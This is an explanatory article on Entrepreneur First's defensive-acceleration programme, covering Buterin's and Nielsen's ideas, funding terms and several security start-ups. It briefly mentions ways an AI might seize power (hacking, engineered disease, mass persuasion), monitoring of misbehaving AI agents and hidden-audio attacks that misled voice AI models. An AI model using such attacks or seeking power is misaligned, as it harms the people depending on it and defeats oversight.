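# Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme for founders of defensive technology and AI safety companies

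## The idea of defensive acceleration and the programme built on it

Defensive acceleration, or def/acc, is the idea that people should speed up the development of technologies that protect against large threats such as pandemics, cyberattack and powerful AI. The London investor Entrepreneur First (EF, also written Entrepreneurs First) ran a programme on this theme for start-up founders from September 2024. EF's co-founder, Matt Clifford, led it. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) invited applications from people who wanted to build a def/acc company but had not yet started one, and said he would also take a very small number of existing teams. Microsoft, which offered the start-ups credits for its cloud service, described EF's autumn cohort in the same terms. Clifford now writes of the programme in the past tense.

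EF, which Clifford and Alice Bentinck founded in 2011, backs people before they have a team and often before they have an idea, according to the venture capital firm Greylock. An ordinary start-up investor buys a share of an existing company. EF's participants spend about three months looking for a cofounder and something to build, and EF then funds some of the teams that form. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, put the number of founding teams at nearly 500 after about a decade. Because EF can set a theme before participants have settled on a product, the theme can influence what they build more than it could in an ordinary fund.

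Clifford came to the subject through his work for the UK government. In 2023 he advised it on creating the AI Safety Institute, then took a sabbatical from EF to help lead the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park that November. Back at EF, he wanted to help make AI turn out well from the private sector, and decided to do so by helping people start defensive companies. He later wrote an AI Action Plan for the government and advised the Prime Minister on AI until summer 2025. His personal website lists his current roles as head of international affairs at Anthropic, the AI developer, and non-executive chair of EF.

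### Buterin's argument

The name def/acc adapts "d/acc", a term that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Clifford recommended the essay to applicants, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Buterin about it on its podcast, told listeners that it had inspired EF's programme. Buterin was responding in part to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up all technological progress. He shares much of its enthusiasm. He notes that the wars and famines of the twentieth century are visible on a chart of life expectancy but small compared with the overall rise, so even a decade of delay would do great harm. He disagrees with e/acc about direction, because he thinks some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others and people have to choose which to pursue.

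Buterin chooses between technologies by looking at the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether an invention makes it easier to act against other people's interests or to resist such acts. Where resisting is easy, conflict kills fewer people and destroys less wealth. Buterin also thinks people underrate a political benefit of good protection, which is that it makes many decisions about who has done harm and what to do about it unnecessary. Groups without a strong central authority find it hard to agree on such decisions, so even democratic organisations often leave them to a small board. A more secure internet reduces the need to hunt down each hacker, and faster vaccines reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease. This is why the "d" stands for decentralisation and democracy as well as defence. Buterin's favourite illustration is Switzerland, whose mountains, he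 argues, helped a country with a weak central government survive severe political pressure, while the open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite kind of politics. A few selected examples are weak evidence, but his argument about avoiding decisions does not depend on them.

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four kinds. Two concern the physical world:

- *Macro* defence covers military hardware such as anti-missile systems, but Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated, including ways for people to live without long international supply chains.
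- *Micro* defence means biology: air filtering, germicidal ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests, and vaccines that local facilities can make from open-source instructions.

The other two concern information, and Buterin separates them by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. *Cyber* defence covers cases where they can easily agree, such as when someone breaks into a digital wallet. Less clear cases, such as misinformation, fall under *info* defence. In this second area, he admires Community Notes, the Twitter system that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

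Buterin argues briefly in the essay that trying to "maximize profit" will not automatically lead to the right directions, and he cites two historical examples. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. He still considers profit compatible with defence. He thinks one attraction of d/acc is that it gives developers something to do besides stopping, and he urges them to build "profitable things" while being far more selective about which. A programme for start-ups fits that advice.

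The economic argument comes from Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute. Clifford's announcement recommends an essay by Nielsen alongside Buterin's but doesn't give its title, and it could be either of two that Nielsen had published in the preceding six months. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) pointed out that safety is often a public good. Many people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so sellers earn too little from it and produce too little of it. His example was the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He suggested that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

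*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that markets produce safety when the danger to the customer is immediate and obvious. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in the aircraft's first year. The Comet never recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets fail to produce safety when harm falls on third parties, arrives slowly, is hard to measure or is spread thinly over many people. An engineered pandemic has most of these features, while a company's exposure to hackers has fewer, because the company buying protection is the one that would suffer the breach. This suggests that founders will find customers far more readily for some kinds of defence than for others.

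### What Clifford kept and what he changed

Clifford does not quote Nielsen, so what he took from him can only be inferred. Four months before the launch, Nielsen had suggested a venture capital fund devoted to such technology. The earlier notes also call technology in general "an actual free lunch", and Clifford later used a similar phrase. Either overlap may be coincidence. The announcement does not mention Nielsen's central worry, which is how to make safety profitable. Clifford does quote Buterin on the need for "active human intention" in choosing technologies, but in a post addressed to people about to start companies, he leaves out the next clause, in which Buterin says that profit will not guide that choice.

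Clifford presents a choice between two responses to a dangerous technology. Society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. Both ideas go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Nielsen quotes. In 2002 Bostrom proposed that people should both slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. Clifford separates the two parts of Bostrom's strategy and takes up the second, because an investor could work on defences. He does not argue against regulation, and had spent part of the previous year helping a government prepare for AI risk.

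The announcement then puts five questions to would-be founders, most of which have a clear ancestor in Buterin's essay.

| Clifford's question | Nearest part of Buterin's scheme |
|---|---|
| What technologies would make a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well? | None of the four kinds of defence; Buterin treats advanced AI separately |
| What tools will governments need against terrorists and others whose offensive cyber capabilities may become much more powerful than they are today? | Cyber defence, with the state as the user |
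| What tools would preserve a shared sense of reality amid hostile information? | Info defence; Clifford suggests "Community notes for everything" |
| What technologies can preserve or amplify human agency when AI is powerful? | Buterin's fear that people will end up as the pets of superintelligent machines |
| What technologies would prevent, detect or mitigate another pandemic, natural or engineered? | Biological defence |

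Clifford makes AI more central to defensive acceleration than Buterin did. Buterin said that d/acc would hold up even if fears about AI proved largely unfounded, whereas Clifford says AI is the area he knows best and one where the idea seems particularly valuable. In a later summary, he describes the programme as one for founders who want a future with powerful AI to go well, and he does not mention pandemics or nuclear war.

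Decentralisation is nearly absent from EF's version of the idea. The word does not appear in the announcement, and the question about cyberattack is written with a government customer in mind. The question about human agency keeps some of the underlying aim, and Microsoft's description of the cohort mentions democratic values and open institutions. But Clifford leaves out the design constraint that a defence should work without giving more power to whoever runs it. In keeping with that constraint, Buterin praises Balvi, a fund for work on airborne disease, for insisting that every project it supports be open source, a condition that EF's announcement does not include.

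Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025), published after EF's cohort had begun, describes what he thinks goes wrong when people drop one part of the idea. Decentralised acceleration without a preference for defence leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to a strongman who offers protection. Decentralised defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and lets cheaters get ahead. Defence without decentralisation is the variant closest to EF's, although Buterin does not mention EF there. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger, citing the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic, and the years that the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. This criticism applies most strongly to a company that sells surveillance or cyber tools to a state, and hardly at all to one that makes air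 filters.

### Whether defence is "close to a free lunch"

Clifford concedes that technology alone will not save anyone, but he writes that better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch" whatever one believes about regulation or popular movements. This is plausible as a remark about politics, because people who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop can both welcome a better vaccine. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought Buterin's essay might be the only thing that both the investor Marc Andreessen and a prominent account warning of AI catastrophe had shared with approval.

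The remark is much weaker if it is read as a claim about costs. Somebody has to pay for defensive technology, and by Nielsen's reasoning buyers will pay least where the harm is most widely shared. Nielsen also sees a drawback that prices don't reflect, which is that the belief that more technology will solve technology's problems shifts power towards the people who understand and build it, and away from everyone else.

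Clifford gives missile defence as an example of defensive technology, writing that Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages if the world had better missile defence. But Nielsen had used the same example a few months earlier to show how hard it is to say what counts as defensive. When Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles in the 1980s, many analysts objected that it would make war more likely, because a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and the Soviet Union, seeing this, might do something rash.

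The best reply to this objection is to choose defences that give their owner no new freedom to attack. Buterin's preference for resilient infrastructure is one example. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation, and he thinks tools for living without those chains have little use in offence. Systems that clean the air in buildings also threaten nobody. This reply answers the objection for much of biology and civil infrastructure, but not for Clifford's missile example.

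A broader problem is dual use, where the same technology can serve attackers and defenders. Nielsen reports that some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive because they may help humans keep up with machines, while others call them "obviously" offensive because companies and governments could use them to control people. Even a vaccine can become a weapon if its owner withholds it from an enemy. Expert opinion also shifts. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, arguing that it would reduce other risks.

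Buterin replies that ideas such as freedom also have unclear boundaries, yet people do not abandon them. Nielsen partly agrees. He thinks it is often clear whether existing products, such as flame-retardant building materials, are defensive, and he regards vaccines as defensive on balance. He is less sure about new technologies whose long-run effects nobody can foresee, and recommends that independent people from varied backgrounds assess them repeatedly. This standard is demanding for a start-up programme, because participants arrive without a product and may change course several times before they have one.

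Some threats may be impossible to defend against. Nielsen describes "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. No such recipe is known to exist. He finds d/acc very sensible if none exist, but if some do, he thinks the only workable protection is for nobody to discover them, and building defences does not help with that.

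The same worry is more immediate with AI, and Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism of his first essay. Critics argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. In his 2025 essay, Buterin largely accepts the point and offers two measures. The milder is legal liability for harm, which could fall on the users, deployers and developers of AI. It could also fall on the owners of any equipment an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. The stronger measure is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. The signatures would cover every device or none,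 which would make it hard to exempt an army.

Both measures limit the dangerous technology itself, and Buterin regards them as stopgaps because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He wants the time they provide to be used to build defences against the ways an AI might seize power: hacking, engineered disease and mass persuasion. Clifford's questions to founders cover all three, but not how to gain that time.

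## How an applicant became a funded founder

Applicants had about eight weeks to apply. Clifford announced the programme on 20 May 2024 and planned a launch event in London ten days later with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. He set an early deadline of 12 June and a final one of 17 July, but filled places as he went, so applicants who waited for the second deadline risked finding the programme full. Those accepted had to join by 2 September.

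The programme then followed the same timetable as every EF programme. Participants had 12 weeks to find a cofounder and an idea, then EF made its investment decision, and another 12 weeks of preparation for a seed round followed. A seed round is a start-up's first sizeable sale of shares, or of rights to shares, to outside investors. Someone who joined on the last day would have reached EF's decision in late November 2024 and finished in mid-February 2025.

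### Getting in

Entrepreneur First tells applicants that it looks for ambition and "founder aptitude", which includes things like a record of getting others to follow one's decisions and a habit of responding to problems by building something. Most of the people it admits have a technical background.

*Reflecting on my time at Entrepreneur First* (2024), by a member of EF's general cohort of April to July 2024, gives the closest account of selection that year. James Richards of EF approached the writer on LinkedIn, and a short series of conversations followed, which the writer found manageable for anyone with a good story about themselves. The writer ignored the offer for a month and accepted only after some chasing, persuaded by anonymised profiles of people who had already committed to the cohort. Richards was also the contact Microsoft gave for people interested in def/acc, so recruitment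 for the two cohorts may well have been similar.

The few existing teams that Clifford planned to accept would go through the same programme but receive EF's investment at the start.

### The first 12 weeks

Everyone else received a stipend for living costs, and in exchange EF got the right, but not the obligation, to invest at its standard price at the end of the 12 weeks. EF could turn down a weak team, and it would not have to pay a higher price to invest in an unusually strong one. In late 2024 EF told applicants that if they formed no company, or EF chose not to invest, it would take no equity and they would owe nothing. Clifford did not give the size of the stipend. In 2026 EF pays £6,000 in London, or £500 a week.

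Participants spend much of this time talking to people. A member of an earlier London cohort of around 80 people, in 2019, recalls in *Entrepreneur First London* having about 45 one-to-one coffees in the first 15 working days. The writer also had a 15-minute meeting each week with one of EF's staff, who might suggest a person to meet or ask what the writer's unfair advantage was. The writer's ideas changed quickly, from harvesting energy for small connected devices in week two to computer vision for building sites in week four and software for planning applications in week six. The 2024 participant spent most of the programme on "customer development", interviewing possible buyers to find out whether anyone needs the product, and thought it boring but necessary.

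The def/acc stream added access to particular people. Clifford ran it himself and promised to advise each team that EF funded. The speakers and advisers he named were:

- Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google
- Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic
- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND and a former US national security official
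- Patrick Vallance, formerly the UK government's chief scientific adviser

Several of them knew from the inside how governments buy and use technology, which would help founders working on pandemics or national security. Clifford did not say how much time founders would get with them.

Microsoft contributed up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service. Start-ups could spend them on clusters of graphics processors for training AI models or on access to existing models from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but not on salaries. Microsoft did not make clear whether $350,000 was the limit for each company or for the whole cohort.

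### What EF paid and what it received

If EF invested, it paid $125,000 for 8 per cent of the company, which implies a valuation of $1,562,500 (125,000 ÷ 0.08). Every team got the same terms, so the valuation doesn't reflect how good EF thought a particular company was.

EF offered another $125,000 through an MFN SAFE. Under a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue at a later funding round. Many SAFEs cap the valuation at which the money converts into shares. EF's MFN SAFE has no cap of its own, but its "most favoured nation" clause lets EF take the best terms that the company gives any other SAFE investor.

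Clifford did not specify the legal form of the 8 per cent stake, though the form affects how much of the company the founders keep. Entrepreneur First (EF) now takes the stake as a "post-money" SAFE, and says that other SAFEs and employee share option pools do not dilute it. Only a priced round, in which investors buy shares at an agreed price, reduces EF's percentage.

Suppose a company later raises $2 million on SAFEs with a post-money cap of $10 million, which includes the money invested through SAFEs. The amount is realistic, as *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* (Lewin, 2026) reported that many EF companies now raise $2 million to $3 million at the end of the programme. The new investors get 20 per cent. The MFN SAFE takes the same cap and converts into 1.25 per cent. The table shows the result under EF's present terms and, for comparison, the result if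 EF held its 8 per cent as ordinary shares. Both columns leave out any option pool or priced round.

| Holder | Calculation | EF's present terms | If the 8% were ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SAFE investors | $2m ÷ $10m | 20% | 20% |
| EF's first investment | $125,000 ÷ $1.5625m | 8% | 6.3% |
| MFN SAFE | $125,000 ÷ $10m | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Founders | What remains | 70.75% | 72.45% |

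With ordinary shares, the new SAFEs would shrink EF's stake and the founders' stake in the same proportion. Under the present terms, the founders bear all of the dilution and end up with 1.7 percentage points less in this example. A priced round would then dilute everyone. If the company sold 20 per cent of its shares in that round, the founders' stake would fall to 56.6 per cent (28.3 per cent each for an equal pair) and the stake from EF's two investments to 7.4 per cent.

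Under the MFN clause, a small early cheque can also increase the stake founders give to the holder of the MFN SAFE. Suppose that before the $2 million arrives, the founders accept $100,000 from a friend on a SAFE capped at $4 million, which gives the friend 2.5 per cent. The holder of the MFN SAFE can then adopt the $4 million cap too, raising its share from 1.25 to 3.125 per cent.

### How it goes wrong

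EF reports that 80 per cent of participants find a cofounder within eight weeks, which would leave one in five without a cofounder four weeks before the investment decision. EF does not publish the share of participants it funds alongside this figure. That share would be far more useful to an applicant, because finding a cofounder does not guarantee investment. In 2019, EF told the cohort at the start of the programme that most of them would not make it to the end.

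The 2019 participant came close to finding a cofounder twice but never did. In one pairing, both people could build the product but neither wanted to sell it. In the other, they got on well but could not agree on a problem worth solving. A shared theme should make such disagreements rarer. Pairs in which neither person wants to sell may become more common, because the def/acc cohort is small, according to Clifford, and a small cohort offers fewer possible pairings. Eighty people can form 3,160 pairs, whereas a hypothetical cohort of 20 can form only 190.

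A deadline also encourages people to settle for a poor match. The 2019 writer thought that EF's staff could easily spot a pair that would fail, while the pair themselves could not. Some teams showed outward signs of trouble, such as speaking to two potential customers and then spending three weeks improving their slides. The 2024 participant, who worked with several cofounders in turn, concluded that only complete honesty shows whether such a relationship is dependable. This participant also regretted arriving tired and without a clear idea of what to look for in a cofounder.

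EF did not invest in the 2024 participant's work. The participant was disappointed to have nothing tangible after so much effort, but carried on with a project alongside someone else. Both writers still recommend EF, and the 2019 participant went through the programme a second time. Both were in general cohorts and wrote under their own names about an investor they may meet again, so their accounts are better evidence of what the 12 weeks are like than of how often participants succeed.

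Defensive companies probably face an extra difficulty at week 12. By then, a team selling security software to businesses can show EF some interested customers, but a team whose natural buyer is a health ministry may have had little more than introductory meetings, however good its product. If EF weighs early demand, it will favour the kinds of defence that, on Nielsen's reasoning, already have a market.

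### Whether such programmes help

EF resembles an accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice for a few months, usually in return for shares. In July 2026, Beyatte reported in *Most accelerators make startups worse. What do the good ones do?* that two researchers at New York University's Stern School of Business had found that 60 to 80 per cent of accelerators leave companies worse off than if they had never applied.

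*Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026) covers about 750,000 US start-ups and 329 accelerators. Simply comparing companies that joined an accelerator with those that didn't would overstate the benefit of joining, because promising companies are more likely to join one and more likely to join a good one. The researchers so used a method from education economics, where "value added" means a teacher's effect on pupils' results after allowing for differences in the pupils each teacher has. They found that most accelerators had negative value added compared with joining none, while a small group produced large gains. Companies from the better programmes later did better on revenue, employment, valuation and acquisitions. Those programmes also led weaker companies to close sooner, which frees the founders to try something else.

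NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value* gives the range of 60 to 80 per cent and names some of the best performers, including Y Combinator, Techstars and Endless Frontier Labs. Hegde founded Endless Frontier Labs, which is a reason to treat the ranking with some care. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding that most programmes do harm, since that reflects badly on the industry.

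Another large study, Strategic Management Society's *Want your startup to grow*, summarises more positive results. In its data on 8,580 start-ups and 408 accelerators in 176 countries, accelerated companies on average raised more venture capital, earned more revenue and created more jobs. The two studies used different samples and methods, and both results could be true, since a few very good programmes can raise the average even when most are harmful. Both studies found large differences between programmes, so neither average is strong evidence about EF.

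Another reason the NYU study transfers poorly to EF is that it estimates what would have happened to a start-up without the accelerator, and most EF participants have no start-up when they join. Without EF, many would have taken a job, stayed in research or founded something later with somebody else. A study of EF would need to compare the careers of the people it admitted with those of the people it nearly admitted. The NYU result applies more directly to the few existing teams in the def/acc cohort, and to the second 12 weeks, when EF works with existing companies. Even there, Baek and Hegde measured commercial success, so their estimates can't show whether a company made the world safer.

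### The route in late 2026

Entrepreneur First (EF) appears to have run the def/acc programme only once. Microsoft invited people to register interest in "future cohorts", but EF advertised its spring 2025 London programme at Oxford University as a general one, with no defensive theme. In September 2026 EF listed programmes in London, Bangalore and San Francisco, none called def/acc. A new cohort would probably need someone else to lead it, since Clifford's move to Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026, according to a letter from the UK science minister, McDonald (2026).

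The nearest thing to a successor was a one-day AI security hackathon in 2025. Prince and Josh, two interns at EF, organised it in two weeks, at first without EF's explicit permission. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, co-hosted it and paid most of the cost. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places, and the interns interviewed the most promising ones using EF's criteria for founders. After an opening talk by Clifford, a dozen teams worked for over 12 hours on projects that had to contribute to AI safety or security and be able to grow into businesses that venture capitalists would fund. EF's *AI Security Hackathon* lists project ideas such as detecting fraud with AI-generated voices, or "sandboxing" AI agents by confining them to a restricted part of a computer. Three teams shared £2,000 in prizes, and the organisers planned another hackathon for 22 November. The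 event helped EF find possible founders, but it did not include a stipend, months of cofounder search or an investment decision.

Someone who wants to start a defensive company through EF now has to apply to one of its general programmes:

| Programme | Next start | Format | Money before a company exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | April 2027 | 12 weeks in London, then about three months in San Francisco for funded teams | £6,000 grant |
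| Bangalore | February 2027 | 14 weeks in Bangalore, then three months in San Francisco for funded teams | 360,000 rupees, before tax |
| The Bridge, for young Europeans | February 2027 | Eight weeks in San Francisco | Housing and meals |
| US funding | Rolling | Three months in San Francisco | Up to $250,000 at the start |
| US fellowship | Rolling | Three months in San Francisco | $10,000 grant and housing |

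EF also runs a London programme for people with at least seven years' experience who have founded or helped to found a start-up. EF closed its French and German schemes in 2025 (Sifted, *Entrepreneurs First scraps France and Germany schemes in favour of US*, 2025).

EF still invests $125,000 for 8 per cent and offers the optional MFN SAFE, which it now funds with a partner, Transpose Platform. The larger change since Clifford's announcement is in location. Clifford offered the second 12 weeks in San Francisco as a choice, but EF now expects funded teams to move there, and only those that do so and incorporate in Delaware can get the MFN money. EF went further in its March 2026 funding announcement, saying that all its companies incorporate in the US and that it expects them to build from San Francisco. Its London terms still provide for companies incorporated in the UK, so the rule may be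 less strict in practice.

EF's argument for the move is commercial. Alice Bentinck, its chief executive, says that American customers sign contracts in weeks while European customers take months, and EF reports that its companies now raise money in half the time and at twice the valuation. Those are EF's own figures, and investors' enthusiasm for AI also grew over the same period. But a founder who hopes to sell cyber defence or disease monitoring to the British government must either move abroad, away from the company's first customer, or stay in London and give up half of the $250,000.

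## Judging whether a company's product is defensive

EF does not appear to have published a list of companies from the def/acc programme. Prince and Josh, the interns behind the 2025 hackathon, write that the cohort "created companies building defensive technologies", but they name none, and neither does Microsoft. Clifford's website lists some EF investments, such as Cleo and Tractable, but does not link any to the programme. Anyone judging the results has to work from companies' dates and products, which can only suggest which ones came from the programme.

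### Which companies may have come from the programme

EF's demo days, where companies pitch to investors, offer the best evidence. The programme was due to end in mid-February 2025, so the April 2025 demo day fits better than the January one. EF listed 24 companies for April and marked none of them as def/acc. Most have nothing to do with the theme, such as one that makes video advertisements and another that makes talking companions for children. EF was also bringing its cohorts from around the world to San Francisco for the second half of the programme, so the list probably mixes several cohorts.

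Three of the April companies fit both the theme and the dates: HelmGuard AI, which then described itself as a cybersecurity company; Parakeet Security, which protects voice AI; and Mutable Tactics, which coordinates military drones. No public statement by EF or the founders seems to call any of them a def/acc company, so they are best described as EF companies of the same period. Mutable Tactics could have been a member even though it was founded in August 2024, because Clifford was open to existing teams and offered to start helping other founders before September. But EF backs similar companies elsewhere in its portfolio. Entrepreneurs First's *New funding for Hadean* (2026) announces a further investment in a military technology company, and in 2024 EF produced Sefira AI, which EF describes as shielding generative AI applications from attack.

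There is no known biosecurity company from the programme. The closest in April was ChronosDx, which makes a very sensitive chip for detecting disease, but EF presented it as a general diagnostics business. Other investors have backed companies on Clifford's themes. Valthos, which builds AI tools for biodefence, raised $30 million from backers including the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. Refute, a British company that counters disinformation, raised £5 million, according to *Refute raises £5 million seed round to advance AI‑powered counter‑disinformation capabilities* from the UK's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. So if EF's cohort produced nothing in these fields, it was not because investors had no interest at all.

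### Five questions to ask about a product

Knowing which companies carried the label would not settle whether their products are defensive. Five questions get closer to that:

1. *Which threat does the product reduce?* A good answer names who would suffer, how, and what would become rarer if the product worked.
2. *Could an attacker use it equally well?* Almost any tool has some use in an attack, so what matters is which side gains more.
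3. *Who pays?* Companies change their products to suit their buyers, which makes the buyer a good guide to what a young company will be selling in three years.
4. *Does protection reach people other than the customer?* A vaccine also protects the neighbours. A burglar alarm may only send the burglar next door.
5. *Would another firm have built it anyway?* The answer determines the company's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a rival would have released the same thing six months later, the company has contributed six months.

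A product is defensive only if it reduces a real threat and helps defenders more than attackers. A product that protects only its buyer and has many competitors can still be defensive, but the world gains little from one more company selling it.

Fundraising shows only that investors expect the company to grow, so it doesn't help answer these questions. A sales pipeline is even weaker evidence, because it includes contracts that nobody has signed. Better evidence would be that customers suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organisations without the product, or that the product stops attacks in independent tests. Few companies this young could provide the customer comparison.

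### HelmGuard and the pull of the compliance budget

HelmGuard automates governance, risk and compliance, the work a company does to check that its risks are under control and to show this to its auditors and regulators. Much of this work is sending questionnaires to suppliers and reading the replies. Tech.eu reports that HelmGuard's AI agents instead collect information from documents and the underlying computer systems, and cite their evidence so that a person can check it. HelmGuard sells to regulated businesses such as banks, insurers and healthcare companies. John Daley, who spent eight years as an executive at the data analysis company Palantir, founded it in 2024 with Jack Miller, who EF says has done research on AI security. They raised a $7.3 million seed round in September 2026 from investors including EF.

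Daley argues that most compliance software was built to document a process. He told Arghire, in *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security*, that using AI to write the documents faster "doesn't help anyone decide anything". Miller adds that an AI system changes whenever its model is updated or it gains access to a new tool, so a periodic certificate may soon describe a system that is no longer in use. These are good reasons to prefer continuous checks, but they don't show that HelmGuard's customers suffer fewer breaches. The benefit the company reports is that assessments now take hours, which saves labour.

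At the April 2025 demo day, HelmGuard was presented as "the first cybersecurity superintelligence platform", with pilots at financial firms. Seventeen months later, its main business was compliance. Its technology for monitoring AI agents as they run, the part closest to Clifford's question about a world with billions of agents, was still in development. HelmGuard seems to have drifted from addressing a broad threat towards selling something that companies already buy. Banks have to spend money on compliance every year because regulators require it, even if nobody attacks them, but far fewer have a budget for dealing with misbehaving agents.

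HelmGuard can also be read more generously. A one-line pitch is poor evidence of what the founders were building in 2025, and compliance could be a sensible way to win customers who later buy monitoring. A bank that already lets HelmGuard read its systems may be more willing to let it monitor other companies' agents, and Daley says the new money will help extend the product to do this. This reading would be more convincing if customers began buying the monitoring without an auditor asking for it.

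An attacker would gain little from HelmGuard's software, though a single up-to-date record of a bank's weak points would be well worth stealing. The protection extends to the bank's clients and, for now, probably few others. HelmGuard also plans a network for organisations to exchange verified information about risks, which could spread the benefit if customers were warned about what another customer had discovered about a supplier.

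The question about rivals is the hardest for HelmGuard. Geordie AI, another London company that secures and governs AI agents, has raised $36.5 million, according to Fortune (2026). A third, Trent AI, raised $13 million in seed funding, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Spotify leaders back London-based AI agent security startup* (2026). Without HelmGuard, a bank could still buy protection for its agents, so HelmGuard probably makes little difference there. Its combination of agent monitoring with compliance may be harder to replace.

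### Asymmetric Security, a narrow product with a broader plan

Asymmetric Security is also an EF company, but it was founded in 2025 and was not at the April demo day, so it probably belongs to a later cohort. It is a useful comparison because its co-founder Alexis Carlier, who previously led AI security programmes at RAND, has explained at length why a company worried about powerful AI should start with something mundane. The other founder, Zainab Ali Majid, spent more than five years at the security firm Stroz Friedberg, where she led breach investigations, according to Entrepreneurs First.

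When the company announced $4.2 million of funding in January 2026, Carlier described the theft of AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as one of the most consequential security risks facing the West (quoted by Arghire in *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*). Asymmetric's product, however, is the investigation of business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into someone's email account and uses it to obtain money or information.

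Carlier described the work in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI-Pilled Cyber Defense*, a podcast interview from early 2026. An investigator searches the email logs for signs of an intruder, such as one user logging in from two distant places at once, then works out what the intruder read, sent or deleted and whether they still have access. Asymmetric's AI agent makes a first pass, and a person checks its work. Existing models got roughly 90 per cent of this right without special training, and the job took a few hours instead of two days to a week.

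The experience gained from these cases links the product to larger threats. Anyone can improve an AI model's hacking by letting it try to break into systems, but improving its investigations requires realistic examples of attacks and experts who can grade the answers. AI developers have few of either. Carlier wants to turn real cases into tests and training environments so that forensic investigation becomes cheap enough to run all the time, instead of only after a breach. HelmGuard's founders may plan a similar progression, but Carlier explains what the narrow product contributes to the broad aim besides revenue.

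Carlier concedes that searching for vulnerabilities is dual use, since whoever finds one can patch it or exploit it. He argues that forensics is different because the investigator looks for traces of someone who has already broken in. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objected that people who know every trick in a phishing email should be good at writing one. Carlier replied that investigators and hackers are separate communities whose skills overlap surprisingly little, and that he expects the same of AI models until they can learn continually and improve at everything. That is a better answer than most security companies could give, but it holds only until models reach that point. It also overlooks that attackers could run an automated investigator on their own intrusions to learn which traces give them away.

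Most of the work comes through insurers, which call in approved firms when a policyholder is hacked. Insurers are promising buyers because they lose more money when a breach does more damage. Carlier favours sharing the tests, but not customers' data, with AI developers, so that the governments and many companies using their models also benefit. By March 2026 Asymmetric Security was creating such tests partly to improve those developers' models, according to its job advertisement *Founding Engineer* (2026).

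Carlier thinks incumbents had not built the same thing partly because security firms often bill by the hour and the market for investigations looks small to a company the size of CrowdStrike. He also thinks security professionals doubt that AI will matter much. That reason is weaker, because people can change their minds about AI far more quickly than a firm can change how it charges.

According to the same advertisement, the platform has helped responders deal with hundreds of attacks. This is evidence that responders use it, and faster investigations may well limit the damage. But the number of attacks handled is not a test of Carlier's larger prediction that far fewer breaches will go undetected.

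### Parakeet Security and a threat still mostly in the laboratory

Parakeet protects AI voice agents, such as one that answers a company's telephone. According to the software directory CyberSecTools, the case for Parakeet is that businesses are adopting voice agents quickly and that speech brings its own risks of manipulation and unauthorised access. The founding team includes audio researchers who worked on Amazon's Alexa and Nova. Parakeet does not appear to have disclosed how much funding it has raised.

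Researchers misled 13 voice AI models with hidden audio, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), but it is unclear how often criminals do anything similar. Doug Szajda, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, has described attacks on commercial voice systems as still mainly proofs of concept. This makes Parakeet's value hard to measure, because a customer that suffers no successful attacks may not have been targeted.

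EF's figures for Parakeet in April 2025 all measured demand: $250,000 of possible deals, six pilots and nine "design partnerships", in which a prospective customer helps to shape the product. EF called this "unheard of" for such a young security company. This demand suggests that businesses were worried about voice attacks, but it isn't evidence that Parakeet could stop them.

A filter that recognises manipulated audio is of little use to an attacker. But Parakeet also looks for weaknesses in voice systems, and by Carlier's reasoning this work is dual use, so its effect depends on who learns of the results. Who is protected also depends on the customer. A filter on one bank's telephone line protects that bank and its callers, while a repair to an AI developer's model protects everyone who uses the model. Parakeet works with both kinds of customer.

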